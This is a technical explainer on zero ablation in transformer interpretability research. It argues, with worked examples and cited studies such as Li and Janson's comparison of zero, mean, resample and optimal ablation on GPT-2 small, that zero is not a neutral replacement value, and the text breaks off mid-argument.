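# Zero ablation and why zero is not a neutral activation value in transformers

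## How a transformer adds up its parts, and what ablation replaces

In zero ablation, a researcher replaces the output of one part of a trained neural network with zero, runs the rest of the network, and compares the result with that of the intact network. If performance on a task drops sharply, the researcher usually concludes that the part mattered for that task. The method is common in research on language models, nearly all of which, including GPT-2 and Llama, are transformers.

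That conclusion rests on the assumption that a part whose output is zero contributes nothing. In one sense this is true of a transformer, because its parts contribute by addition and adding zero changes nothing. But it doesn't follow that the later parts of the model then compute as if nothing were there.

### The residual stream

A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. It then keeps one running vector per token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

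The layers come in pairs, an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward network). Each layer takes the stream as its input, computes something, and adds the result back in. Attention layers consist of several heads that work in parallel. At any one position, then, the stream after the last layer is

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{\text{heads}} h + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m .$$

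A final matrix, the unembedding, turns this vector into one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next token. Since that step is linear apart from a rescaling, the logits are also a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write this sum with one term per head, one per MLP and one for the embedding in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. A component's term is its direct effect on the logits. But its output is also part of the input to every later layer, so removing it changes what those layers add. Whatever a component adds stays in the vector unless a later component adds its negative.

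An attention head moves information between positions. It multiplies the stream at position $i$ by a learned matrix to get a query $q_i$, and the stream at each position $j$ up to $i$ by two others to get a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. Its output is

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

The dot product of query and key is a score for position $j$, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each of those two vectors. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the values with these weights, and the matrix $W_O$ maps the average to a vector of the same width as the stream. Textbooks describe attention as concatenating the results of all heads and multiplying them by one big matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is the same as adding each head's output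 separately, which is why it makes sense to remove one head and keep the others.

An MLP works on one position at a time. Apart from the choice of letters, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, write its output as

$$m = W_2\, n + b_2, \qquad n = \sigma(W_1 x + b_1),$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. A neuron is one entry of $n$. Every neuron has a fixed output vector, a column of $W_2$, and its activation sets how much of that vector enters the sum.

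A direction is a more abstract kind of part, a vector $d$ of length one in the space of the residual stream. The dot product $x \cdot d$ measures how much of the stream lies along it. Researchers often look for directions that correspond to a concept, such as the language of the text. Any neuron or head can add to the stream along a given direction.

### Biases and normalization

The terms $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned biases, constants that the model adds regardless of the input. Ferrando and colleagues name Llama, PaLM and OLMo among the many recent models that omit them. A model without biases can still have constants in its activations. Elhage and colleagues note that one can rewrite any model with biases as a model without them by adding a dimension whose value is always 1.

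The formulas for heads and MLPs above leave out one step. Before each layer, and again before the unembedding, a modern transformer normalizes the stream, which means that it rescales the vector to a standard size. The older version is LayerNorm, from Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*:

$$\operatorname{LayerNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + b .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $x$, the gain $g$ and the bias $b$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the subtraction of the mean and divided by the root mean square of the $d$ entries instead:

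$$\operatorname{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}} .$$

Implementations add a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) describes RMSNorm as the usual choice now. With a gain of one and no bias, LayerNorm turns the vector (3, 1, 1, −1) into roughly (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41), and RMSNorm turns it into roughly (1.73, 0.58, 0.58, −0.58). In both cases, each output entry depends on every input entry.

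### What goes in place of the output

Zero is only one of the values that a researcher can put in. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, have a notation that makes the options easy to compare. Let $A(x)$ be the output of component $A$ on input $x$, and let $M_A(x, a)$ be the model's result on $x$ when the researcher overwrites that output with $a$. The common methods differ only in $a$:

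- Zero ablation: $a = 0$.
- Mean ablation: $a = \mathbb{E}[A(X')]$, the component's average output over a reference distribution of inputs $X'$.
- Resample ablation: $a = A(X')$, its output on one input drawn at random from that distribution.
- Counterfactual ablation: $a = A(\pi(x))$, its output on an edited copy $\pi(x)$ of the current input, for example the same sentence with other names in it.
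- Optimal ablation: $a = \arg\min_{a'} \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}(M_A(X, a'), M(X))$, the one constant that keeps the ablated model's results closest to those of the intact model, as measured by a loss $\mathcal{L}$.

Papers use the term "resample ablation" differently. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use it for runs with a deliberately corrupted prompt, which is closer to the counterfactual method in this list. In the counterfactual method, the edited copy of the input still shares most of its words with the original, so the replacement value can carry information about the input it is meant to hide. Li and Janson therefore call this method a partial ablation. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are total in their sense because the replacement does not depend on the current input.

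The replacement values can be far apart. Suppose a head writes two numbers into the stream, and that on four reference inputs it writes (4, 1), (4, −1), (6, 1) and (6, −1). On the current input it writes (6, 1), and everything else in the stream adds up to (1, 2), so the full stream is (7, 3). Zero ablation replaces the head's output with (0, 0), and the stream becomes (1, 2). Mean ablation uses (5, 0), which gives (6, 2). Resample ablation might draw (4, −1), which gives (5, 1).

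All three erase what the head contributed about this particular input. But only zero ablation pushes the head's first number outside its usual range, since that number is never below 4 on the reference inputs. The mean, (5, 0), is also not an output that the head produced on any of the four inputs. These numbers are not enough to work out the optimal ablation value, which depends on what the later layers do with the stream. Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

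The reference distribution also matters, because averaging removes what varies across the reference inputs and keeps what they have in common. If every reference sentence has a name in the same place, a head's mean output can still encode that a name belongs there, but not which name.

### Where the zero goes

"We set the head to zero" is an incomplete description of an experiment, because a transformer has many places where values can be set to zero, and zeroing each one is a different intervention.

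| Where the zero goes | What the model then computes |
|---|---|
| One neuron's activation | The MLP's output loses that neuron's vector; the other neurons and $b_2$ stay |
| All neurons of an MLP | The MLP adds only its bias $b_2$ |
| An MLP's whole output | The MLP adds nothing, and $b_2$ goes too |
| One head's output | The sum loses one term; the other heads of the layer are unaffected |
| A head's query | Every position gets the same weight |
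| The key at one position | That position's score becomes 0, which can raise or lower its weight |
| The value at one position | The position keeps its weight but contributes nothing |
| One attention weight | The same loss from the average, for the one query position concerned |
| A whole layer's output | The stream passes the layer unchanged |
| The projection onto a direction $d$ | The stream $x$ becomes $x - (x \cdot d)\,d$ |

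Zeroing the query is the case most likely to surprise readers, because the head keeps writing to the residual stream. Every dot product becomes zero, and softmax turns equal scores into equal weights. A head that had given three positions the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 now gives each of them a third, so it writes a different average of their values.

Researchers can remove attention to a token either before or after the softmax, and the results differ. Suppose a head's attention weights over three tokens are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Setting the 0.7 to zero after the softmax leaves weights of 0, 0.2 and 0.1, which no longer sum to one, so the head's output shrinks. Setting that token's score to minus infinity before the softmax gives weights of 0, 0.67 and 0.33, because the softmax redistributes its share to the other tokens.

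Unlike the other ablations, setting a direction to zero removes what all earlier components have contributed along it. In the small example above, take $d$ = (1, 0). Zeroing the head's output lowers the stream's first entry from 7 to 1, since the head supplied 6 of the 7. Removing the direction lowers that entry to 0 and leaves the second entry at 3. Later layers can write along $d$ again unless the researcher repeats the operation after each of them.

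An ablation experiment has to specify more than the location. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that define one, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether the researcher changes a component's output for all later components or for a single receiver. Seven well-known studies compared in the paper all used different combinations. Researchers can also interpret "the rest of the model runs as usual" in different ways. In one analysis, Elhage and colleagues zeroed head outputs but froze all attention weights at their original values, so the zeros could not change where any later head attended. *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses two styles of zero ablation.

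### Removing a part, or removing everything else

In most ablation studies of this kind, researchers are looking for a circuit, a subset of components that is supposed to carry out some behaviour. To test whether the circuit is necessary, they ablate it and leave the rest of the model alone, which should disrupt the behaviour. To test whether it is sufficient, they ablate everything outside it, and the behaviour should remain.

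Heimersheim and Nanda stress that necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. If a later component acts as an OR gate on inputs A and B, ablating A breaks nothing because B is enough, even though A alone can also sustain the behaviour. If the component acts as an AND gate, ablating A breaks the behaviour, but A alone cannot sustain it. Both arrangements occur in real models. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that take over a task only after the researcher has ablated the heads that normally perform it.

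Their paper is also the standard example of a sufficiency test. The model had to finish a sentence with the right name. For example, if the sentence introduces Mary and John and then has John giving a drink to somebody, the right name is Mary. The proposed circuit had 26 attention heads and covered 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. To test it, they overwrote the other 99% or so and left the MLPs running. Almost everything that attention adds to the stream in such a test is a replacement value, so an unsuitable value can do far more damage than when a researcher removes a single head.

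Removing any large enough set of components hurts a model, which weakens tests of whether a circuit is necessary. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) control for this by zeroing the circuit, then zeroing a random set of components outside it with the same size and the same mix of heads and MLPs. They count only the difference in accuracy between the two as evidence that the circuit is necessary. This control also subtracts some of the damage that comes from using zero as the replacement value. It would not subtract all of it if the circuit's components normally have outputs further from zero than the random ones do.

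### Where the practice comes from

Ablation is older than language models. Neuroscientists have long inferred what a brain region does from what a patient or animal loses when that region is damaged, and engineers who prune networks set weights or whole units to zero to see how much they can remove before accuracy falls. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) still defines ablation as zeroing or neutralizing components, and calls it a common first step because it is simple. It cites a 2019 paper by Meyes and colleagues for the method.

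It is unclear who first zeroed internal components of a language model. Arora, in *The Hittite problem*, guessed that it was the blogger nostalgebraist, who zeroed internal layers in 2020, but Li and Janson's list of studies that zero internal components begins with 2019 work by Baan and colleagues and by Lakretz and colleagues. Early work on transformer circuits did not question the choice of zero. Elhage and colleagues remarked in December 2021 that to ablate an activation one can multiply it by zero "and we're done".

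Within a year, Wang and colleagues reported that zero ablation gave noisy results in their knockouts. They called zero "an arbitrary value", suggested that later components might rely on the average activation as an implicit bias term, and replaced activations with their means instead. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal for testing explanations of model behaviour, raises three objections: zero ablation takes the model off-distribution in an unprincipled way, can unpredictably raise or lower measured performance, and removes variation in a component's output that the model may need. It raises the same objections to mean ablation and favours resampling.

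Researchers still use zero ablation despite this, largely because it is convenient. It requires no reference distribution, second input or optimization. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that score another model's answers), recommends zero ablation when the researcher has no contrasting pair of inputs, but warns that it is out-of-distribution by construction. Li and Subramani (2026) used zeros in their main experiments and means as a check. They write in their appendix that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component.

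## What a neutral value would have to be

Whether zero is neutral depends on what "neutral" means, and the word can mean at least five things when it describes a replacement value:

- The value carries no information about the current input.
- It adds nothing to the residual stream.
- It is typical of what the component writes.
- It leaves the rest of the model working as before, apart from the missing information.
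- It stands for "no evidence", so that later layers favour no answer over any other.

A constant carries no information about the input, because it is the same for all inputs. Only zero adds nothing to the residual stream. The other three properties do not follow from these two, as a small example shows.

Suppose a model classifies statements as true or false, and half of them are true. One component writes a single number $a$ into the residual stream: 1 if the statement is true and 3 if it is false. Later layers output "false" with probability $1/(1+e^{-4(a-2)})$, which is 0.02 when $a$ is 1 and 0.98 when $a$ is 3. A neuron unrelated to the task also takes $a$ as input. Its activation is $\max(0, 1-a)$, which is 0 for every statement.

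| | Replace with 0 | Replace with 1 | Replace with 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adds nothing to the stream | Yes | No | No |
| Typical of the component | No | Yes | It is the average, but never occurs |
| Leaves the unrelated neuron alone | No, switches it on | Yes | Yes |
| Stands for "no evidence" | No | No | Yes |

With the component set to zero, the model assigns "true" a probability of 0.9997 for every statement, which is higher than it assigned to any true statement with the component intact. A researcher who zeroes the component to remove its evidence therefore introduces stronger evidence than the component ever supplied.

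Zero can be the "no evidence" value for some components. It would be for this one if the component wrote −1 and 1 and later layers put the threshold at 0. This depends on the weights and can differ for each component. It doesn't follow from the fact that adding zero changes nothing. The other properties don't always occur together either. In the table, 1 is a typical value but strong evidence for one answer, while 2 is no evidence for either answer but the component never writes it.

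### Typical values and "no evidence" in practice

Zero is a more typical activation in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) identified the 1% of units most involved in each of several grammatical phenomena, then ablated them by setting them either to zero or to a mean activation. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, the mean was around 0.0001 or less, and the performance drops under the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, whose mean activations are often well away from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. The mean was taken over all units in all layers, so it can be close to zero even when individual units are far above or below it. For the five models, the experiment mostly compared zero with a number very near zero, so the high correlations are limited evidence that zero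 is typical of individual units.

The idea of a "no evidence" value has a longer history in research on input attribution, which measures how much each pixel or word contributed to a network's output. Many of these methods compare the real input with a baseline meant to represent absence, often a black image. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) pointed out that the baseline has to be a possible input, so nothing distinguishes a missing pixel from a black one. The paper called zero a reasonable choice, "although arbitrary", because a network's output is often near zero when its input is.

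Later work defined neutrality by the model's output instead of by the blackness of the input. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) defines a neutral baseline as an input that lies on the classifier's decision boundary, and *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) adopts the same requirement. This requirement does not identify a unique value, because even a single-layer network with two or more continuous features has infinitely many inputs on its boundary. A neutral output also does not make the input a sensible one. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which deals with medical data, therefore distinguishes basic missingness, where the classifier's output is near neutral, from semantic missingness, where the baseline is also a plausible input that resembles the original and lacks only the evidence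 for the diagnosis. A blank scan might have basic missingness, but it would not have semantic missingness because it lacks much more than that evidence.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) applies the "no evidence" idea to components inside a language model. In a task much like the example above, four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judged paired statements, one true and one false, worded identically except for the attribute asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. For such a neuron, let $m$ be the midpoint of its activations on the two statements in a pair, and let $\Delta$ be its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the one being judged. Any replacement value $v$ then corresponds to a "dose"

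$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta} .$$

The dose is +1 at the neuron's own activation, −1 at the activation for the opposite statement, and 0 at the midpoint, where the neuron favours neither verdict.

Zero ablation has a dose of $2m/\Delta$, so it is neutral only if the midpoint $m$ is zero. Ahmad and colleagues found that this is rare for neurons specialised in a task. In the example above, $m$ is 2, and zero ablation has a dose of +2 for a true statement and −2 for a false one. For the false statement, zero ablation is twice as far from neutral as a complete swap with its true counterpart.

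The formula also causes problems for mean ablation. On a balanced set of statements the mean is neutral on average, but a pair with a small difference $\Delta$ has a small denominator, and on some pairs the dose was as large as 5.1. A single constant can be the "no evidence" value for all pairs only if they share a midpoint. The construction also needs a task with two opposed answers. With more than two, the dose depends on which later component uses the value.

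### The argument for zero

The usual case for zero ablation seldom appears in full, but its parts are easy to find. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a survey, describes zero ablation as eliminating a head's contribution completely and therefore as a clear test of necessity. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, used both zero and mean ablation to cut connections inside GPT-2 small, with the aim of making its text less toxic. They argued that this was unlikely to teach the model anything new, because ablation "strictly decreases the amount of information available to the model's computation". Put together, the argument runs as follows:

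1. A zero carries no information about the input.
2. A zero adds nothing to the residual stream.
3. So whatever performance the model loses is the value of the information that the component supplied.

The two premises are true, but the conclusion follows only if we also assume that performance depends only on how much information the later layers receive. That might hold if somebody retrained those layers after every ablation to make the best use of the remaining information. But their weights are fixed, so they apply the same functions to whatever values they receive. In the example, setting the component to zero leaves less information available, as Li and colleagues would expect, but the model still acts on a definite and often false indication that the statement is true.

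The damage zero ablation causes is an unreliable measure of the information it removes. A component that writes 5 on every input supplies no information about the input, but setting its output to zero can still severely damage the model if later layers rely on the 5. A component that writes 0 for true statements and 2 for false ones does supply information, and zero ablation removes it by making the output 0 for both. But this changes nothing on true statements, so a researcher who tested only those would record no effect, even though the component determines the model's answer.

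A more cautious version of the argument is defensible. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge when developers train models to reason, zeroes heads and treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the head is necessary "under complete removal". It does not claim that zero is the only correct replacement. The paper uses zero partly because the feasible versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. That is a weak reason to prefer zero as a measure of lost information, because zero could separate the groups merely by being further from the normal output of some heads than of others. It is a better reason if the question is what happens to the model when a head's entire output is removed, including its constant part.

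### An effect needs two values

Any ablation, not only zero ablation, measures a head's effect as the difference between two runs, one with the head's real output $A(x)$ and one with some other value $a$. The effect therefore depends on $a$ as well as on the head, and it is undefined until the researcher chooses $a$. Oskin (2026) explains in *Through the Looking Glass* that no output value counts as absence in a transformer, so every ablation has to put some other value there.

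The theory of causation also defines effects by comparing two settings. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines the total effect of a variable as the output when the variable has the value $x'$ minus the output when it has the value $x$. For the indirect effect through a component, it keeps the input at $x$, gives the component the value it would have had under $x'$, and again subtracts the output at $x$. Neither definition contains a term for the effect of $x$ on its own.

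Ablation studies can hide this by describing the experiment as a switch. Geiger and colleagues formalise an ablation as a simplified model with an input, an output and one binary variable, which is 0 when the component runs normally and 1 when the researcher has ablated it. The variable is 1 whether the ablation uses zeros, means or projections. This description is accurate only if the ablation causes the specific loss of ability that the researcher predicted and leaves other behaviour unchanged. If zeroing a component also activates unrelated neurons, as in the example, it is inaccurate to call the component "off". Geiger and colleagues add that even a successful ablation shows only whether a model uses a concept, not how.

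Naming both values is not quite enough, because the effect of switching between them also depends on the state of the rest of the model. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect researchers usually attribute to one component contains interaction terms, which measure how much its effect depends on the other components. In GPT-2 small, these terms made some components look more important than they were and hid others.

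### Deletion and spoofing

If the measured damage is not simply the value of lost information, it would help to know how much of it is. Li and Janson approached this by making the question behind an ablation precise. They ask for the best performance that the model could have achieved on a task without the component. The rest of the model has to stay as it is, and the ablation has to be total: the replacement $A$, constant or random, must be statistically independent of the input $X$. The damage is the ablation loss gap,

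$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, A),\, M(X)\big),$$

where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the intact model's probabilities and those of the ablated model. It is zero when the two agree and grows without limit as the ablated model rules out answers that the intact model favoured.

Deletion and spoofing can both widen the gap. Deletion is the loss of the information that $A(x)$ carried about this particular input. Spoofing is the harm caused by information that the replacement itself carries. The replacement may either make the model process $x$ as though it were some other input $x'$, or conflict with the information from the remaining components, giving later layers a combination that never occurred in training and that they did not learn to handle sensibly.

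The true-or-false example separates these effects. Replacing the component's output with 2 makes the model answer "false" with probability one half, a sensible judgment without the evidence, and the gap is 0.60. Resample ablation draws 1 or 3 at random, so half the time it changes nothing and half the time it makes the model confident in the wrong answer. The average gap is 1.93. Replacing the output with zero gives a gap of 0.05 for true statements and 7.77 for false ones, or 3.91 on average. All three methods delete the same information, so the larger averages come from what the replacement values convey. In Li and Janson's version of the example, the intact model is completely certain of its answers. Deletion then gives a gap of log 2, about 0.69, while inserting the other input's value gives an infinite gap.

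They prefer this distinction to the common complaint that ablation takes a model off-distribution. They argue that one can nearly always infer a neuron's activation from the others in its layer, so almost any intervention creates a combination of values that no real input produces. This includes interventions that are harmless because later layers respond to the new value as they did to the old one. Conversely, resampling in the example uses only values that the component actually writes, 1 and 3, and still spoofs.

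### Why the best constant gives the smallest gap

Every total ablation deletes all the information that the component conveyed about the input, so the loss of information cannot explain why one total ablation causes more damage than another. Li and Janson conclude that the right measure is the total ablation with the smallest gap, and they prove that ablating with some constant value always achieves this minimum.

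For any fixed value $a$, let

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

be the gap when the researcher writes $a$ on every input. Now take any total ablation, with a possibly random replacement $A$. Because $A$ is independent of $X$, one can fix its value first, average over inputs to get $g(A)$, and then average over the values that $A$ takes:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_A\,[\,g(A)\,] .$$

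The optimal constant $a^*$ minimizes $g$, so $g(a^*) \le g(a)$ for every $a$. An average of numbers that are all at least $g(a^*)$ is itself at least $g(a^*)$. Hence

$$\Delta_{\text{opt}} = g(a^*) \le \Delta .$$

The proof covers zero, mean and resample ablation, but not counterfactual ablation, whose replacement depends on the current input.

The mean is the optimal constant when the rest of the model responds linearly to the component, with coefficients that don't depend on the component's output, and the loss is squared error. Under those conditions, the optimal constant is the point with the smallest average squared distance from the component's outputs, which is their mean. Transformers are far from linear, so the mean can be an arbitrarily bad choice. No formula gives the optimal constant in general, so researchers search for it by gradient descent.

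### The test on GPT-2 small

Li and Janson compared the methods on the task from Wang and colleagues in which GPT-2 small has to finish a sentence with the right name. They ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs separately. For the optimal method, they fitted one constant per token position and restricted each head's constants to values the head could output. They did not ablate the padding token at the start of each prompt, since it is identical for every prompt and heads often attend to it when no other token stands out. Zero ablation would have done more damage if they had included this token.

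For the counterfactual comparison, they took each replacement from a copy of the prompt with other, randomly chosen names.

| Replacement | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
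| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, a suitable constant did 11.1% of the damage that zero did. Both constants delete all of the component's information about the prompt, so deletion accounts for at most 11.1% of the zero-ablation gap, and spoofing accounts for at least the other 88.9%. (The 88.9% in the counterfactual row is a coincidence.) The true share of spoofing could be higher, because the optimal constant may still spoof a little and the search for it may have stopped short of the best value. The averages are similar, with an optimal gap of 0.0035 that is 6% of the zero-ablation gap of 0.0584.

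On these figures, resample ablation does nearly as much damage on average as zero ablation. Mean ablation does less, but still more than eleven times as much as the optimal constant. It is therefore a mistake to assume that the damage from mean ablation must be lost information, just as it is for zero ablation.

If spoofing multiplied every component's gap by the same factor, zero ablation would overstate importance but still rank the components correctly. A rank correlation of 0.590 suggests that it often ranks them incorrectly. This can do more harm than inflated numbers, because researchers commonly use ablation to decide which heads deserve further study.

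The 0.907 is meaningful only to the extent that counterfactual ablation is a good yardstick, while the 89% doesn't depend on it. Li and Janson consider counterfactual ablation the best of the earlier methods because the edited prompt shares most of its words with the original, which keeps the replacement consistent with the rest of the model. But it can still cause spoofing, since a head that would have conveyed "Mary" now conveys some other name. Li and Janson make this criticism themselves in slides for a conference talk. Counterfactual ablation removes less information than optimal ablation but causes a larger loss, so a good part of its loss must also come from spoofing. The problem seems to be concentrated in a few components, since the table's two gaps are close for the median component but differ on average by a factor of eight. The 0.907 therefore shows that two methods with different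 weaknesses largely agree, which is useful evidence, though neither method gives the true answer.

### Is the best performance the right standard?

Li and Janson treat the best constant as the reference point, so they attribute the whole difference between the zero gap and the optimal gap to harm done by the zero. But the difference could also be explained by the fitted constant helping the model, since a search procedure chose it for making the ablated model do well on this task.

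The best constant could help the model by giving it a default answer. If the example is changed so that 90% of the statements are true and the intact model is always certain and right, the best constant makes the model answer "true" with probability 0.9, and the gap falls from 0.69 to 0.33. If the researcher counts right answers instead, the ablated model answers "true" every time and scores 90%, so a component that does all of the judging appears to add only ten percentage points. This correctly measures how well the model could do without the component, since anyone who knows the proportions can guess "true", but it is a misleading description of what the component does in the intact model.

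The risk depends on the loss function used to fit the constant. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fits it to the correct answers of the task, so a constant can score well by making the ablated model more accurate than the intact one. Li and Janson instead measure the gap between the ablated model's predictions and the intact model's. This gap cannot fall below zero, and a constant that corrects the intact model's errors widens it. Their constants can still supply a default, because the intact model's predictions also have common features.

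Defaults probably don't explain most of the difference on the name task. The prompts follow a few templates and always call for a name, so a fitted constant, a component's mean output over the same prompts, and its output on a counterfactual prompt can all convey that a name comes next. Yet the mean and counterfactual replacements had average gaps of 0.0405 and 0.0296, compared with 0.0035 for the fitted constant. Because later layers are nonlinear, the fitted constant might still supply a better default than the mean, and the experiment does not rule this out. The objection is stronger for components that mainly supply a constant, because optimal ablation can restore that constant and make the component appear unimportant.

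Optimal ablation can also leave some spoofing in place. In the example, 2 lies between the two real values and leads later layers to produce a hedged output, but a component may have no such value. Li and Janson concede that when a component normally transmits strong and exact information, every possible output may convey something definite. The best constant is then only the least misleading one, and the optimal gap overstates how much deletion alone increases the loss.

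The error can also go in the opposite direction. The search may find a constant that activates a mechanism the intact model does not use for the task, and the gap then understates how much the model normally relies on the component. Li and Janson doubt that this happens much on complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. But Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small on this same task, which weakens that argument for this model. Ahmad and colleagues later reported that seven of the ten backup heads they could test were already active in the intact model, where they opposed the main signal, and that ablating the source of the signal stopped this opposition. If so, the model has fewer spare mechanisms than the word "backup" implies, but a constant chosen for the lowest loss can still reduce the loss by stopping the opposition.

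## Nonzero means and biases

For many components, the output written to the residual stream includes a vector that is the same on every input. This constant part carries no information about the text, but later layers were trained with it present. Zero ablation removes it along with the rest of the output, so a component can look important merely because its average output is far from zero.

### A constant part and a varying part

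Let $m$ be the average of a component's output over the reference distribution. Its output on any input $x$ is then

$$h(x) = m + d(x), \qquad \mathbb{E}[d(X)] = 0 .$$

Mean ablation removes the variation $d(x)$ and keeps the mean $m$. Zero ablation removes both, so it is equivalent to mean ablation followed by subtracting the constant vector $m$ from the stream. The subtraction removes no further information about the input, because the component's output no longer depends on the input after mean ablation.

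Wang and colleagues called this constant part an implicit bias term. They suggested that losing it might have made their zero-ablation results noisy, but they did not measure how much of the noise it explained.

The split also shows how far each method moves a component from its real output. If a researcher writes a constant $a$, the change is $h(x) - a = (m - a) + d(x)$, and its squared length is

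$$|h(x) - a|^2 = |m - a|^2 + 2\,(m - a)\cdot d(x) + |d(x)|^2 .$$

The middle term averages to zero because $d$ does, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\,|h(X) - a|^2 = |a - m|^2 + V, \qquad V = \mathbb{E}\,|d(X)|^2 .$$

$V$ is the total variance, the sum of the variances of the output's entries. Only the term $|a - m|^2$ depends on $a$, and it is smallest when $a = m$. The expected squared change is therefore $V$ for mean ablation and $|m|^2 + V$ for zero ablation. Resample ablation gives $2V$, since both the real output and its replacement vary. For the head in the earlier example, which wrote (4, 1), (4, −1), (6, 1) and (6, −1), the figures are 2 for the mean, 27 for zero and 4 for resampling. If $|m|^2$ is smaller than $V$, zero ablation changes the output less than resampling does.

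Suppose a component writes a single number, 9 or 11 with equal chance, and the loss is half the squared change. Zero ablation changes the output by 9 or by 11, so it costs

$$\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{81 + 121}{2} = 50.5 .$$

Mean ablation replaces the number with 10, which is always off by 1, and gives a loss of 0.5. No other constant gives a lower loss, so 0.5 is the loss from removing the information about whether the number was 9 or 11. That is about 1% of the loss from zero ablation, and the other 50 points come from removing the constant 10.

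If another component writes −3 or 3 with a mean of zero, zero ablation and mean ablation both raise the loss by 4.5. Losing this component's information raises the loss nine times as much as losing the information in the 9-or-11 component, yet zero ablation ranks it far lower, at 4.5 against 50.5.

This may have affected the results of *Thinking Sparks!*, which used zero ablation partly because mean ablation hardly distinguished between groups of heads. In a pilot on a small reasoning model, mean-ablating five "reasoning" heads lowered the score on a set of competition mathematics problems from about 60 to about 50, as did mean-ablating five heads from the base model's circuit. In the main experiment, zeroing the reasoning heads lowered the score from 66.2 to 59.0, and zeroing the base-model heads lowered it to 53.0. The two experiments had different baselines and may have used different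 heads, so the comparison is rough. But if two groups of heads do equal damage under mean ablation and unequal damage under zero ablation, the difference comes from removing the heads' mean outputs and is not evidence that one group supplied more information about the problem.

### The smallest change is not always the least damaging

The derivation shows that the mean is the constant closest to the real outputs on average, but not that it is neutral. Distance is a poor guide to damage because a small change along one direction may affect later layers more than a large change along another. Later layers are also nonlinear, so the effect need not grow smoothly with the size of the change.

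Suppose a component writes 0 or 10 with equal probability, and some later neurons activate only for values between 4 and 6, which never occur on real inputs. Mean ablation writes 5 and activates those neurons. Zero ablation does not, even though its expected squared change is larger, at 50 compared with 25 for mean ablation. If activating those neurons distorts the prediction badly enough, zero is the better choice. Li and Janson's results on the name task show that the mean can be a poor choice in a real model too.

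Pruning research offers another example of a large change with little effect, in this case a change in a neuron's input. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache, 2025) removed half of the MLP neurons in DeiT-Base, an image-classification transformer. It selected the neurons whose activations varied least and replaced each with its mean, which minimizes the squared change in the activations. Accuracy fell from 81.73% to 66.40%. When the variance was measured just before the activation function instead of just after it, accuracy fell to 0.43%. The model's activation function, GELU, squeezes negative inputs into a range of roughly −0.2 to 0, so a neuron's input can vary widely while its output hardly changes. Ranking neurons by the variance of their inputs therefore selects the wrong ones to remove.

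### Moving a constant changes the result of zero ablation

There is a more basic objection to zero, which does not depend on how much damage it does. One can move a constant out of a component and into a bias without changing what the model computes. Let the 9-or-11 component add its output to a bias of 3, and then rewrite the model so that the component writes 10 less and the bias is 10 more:

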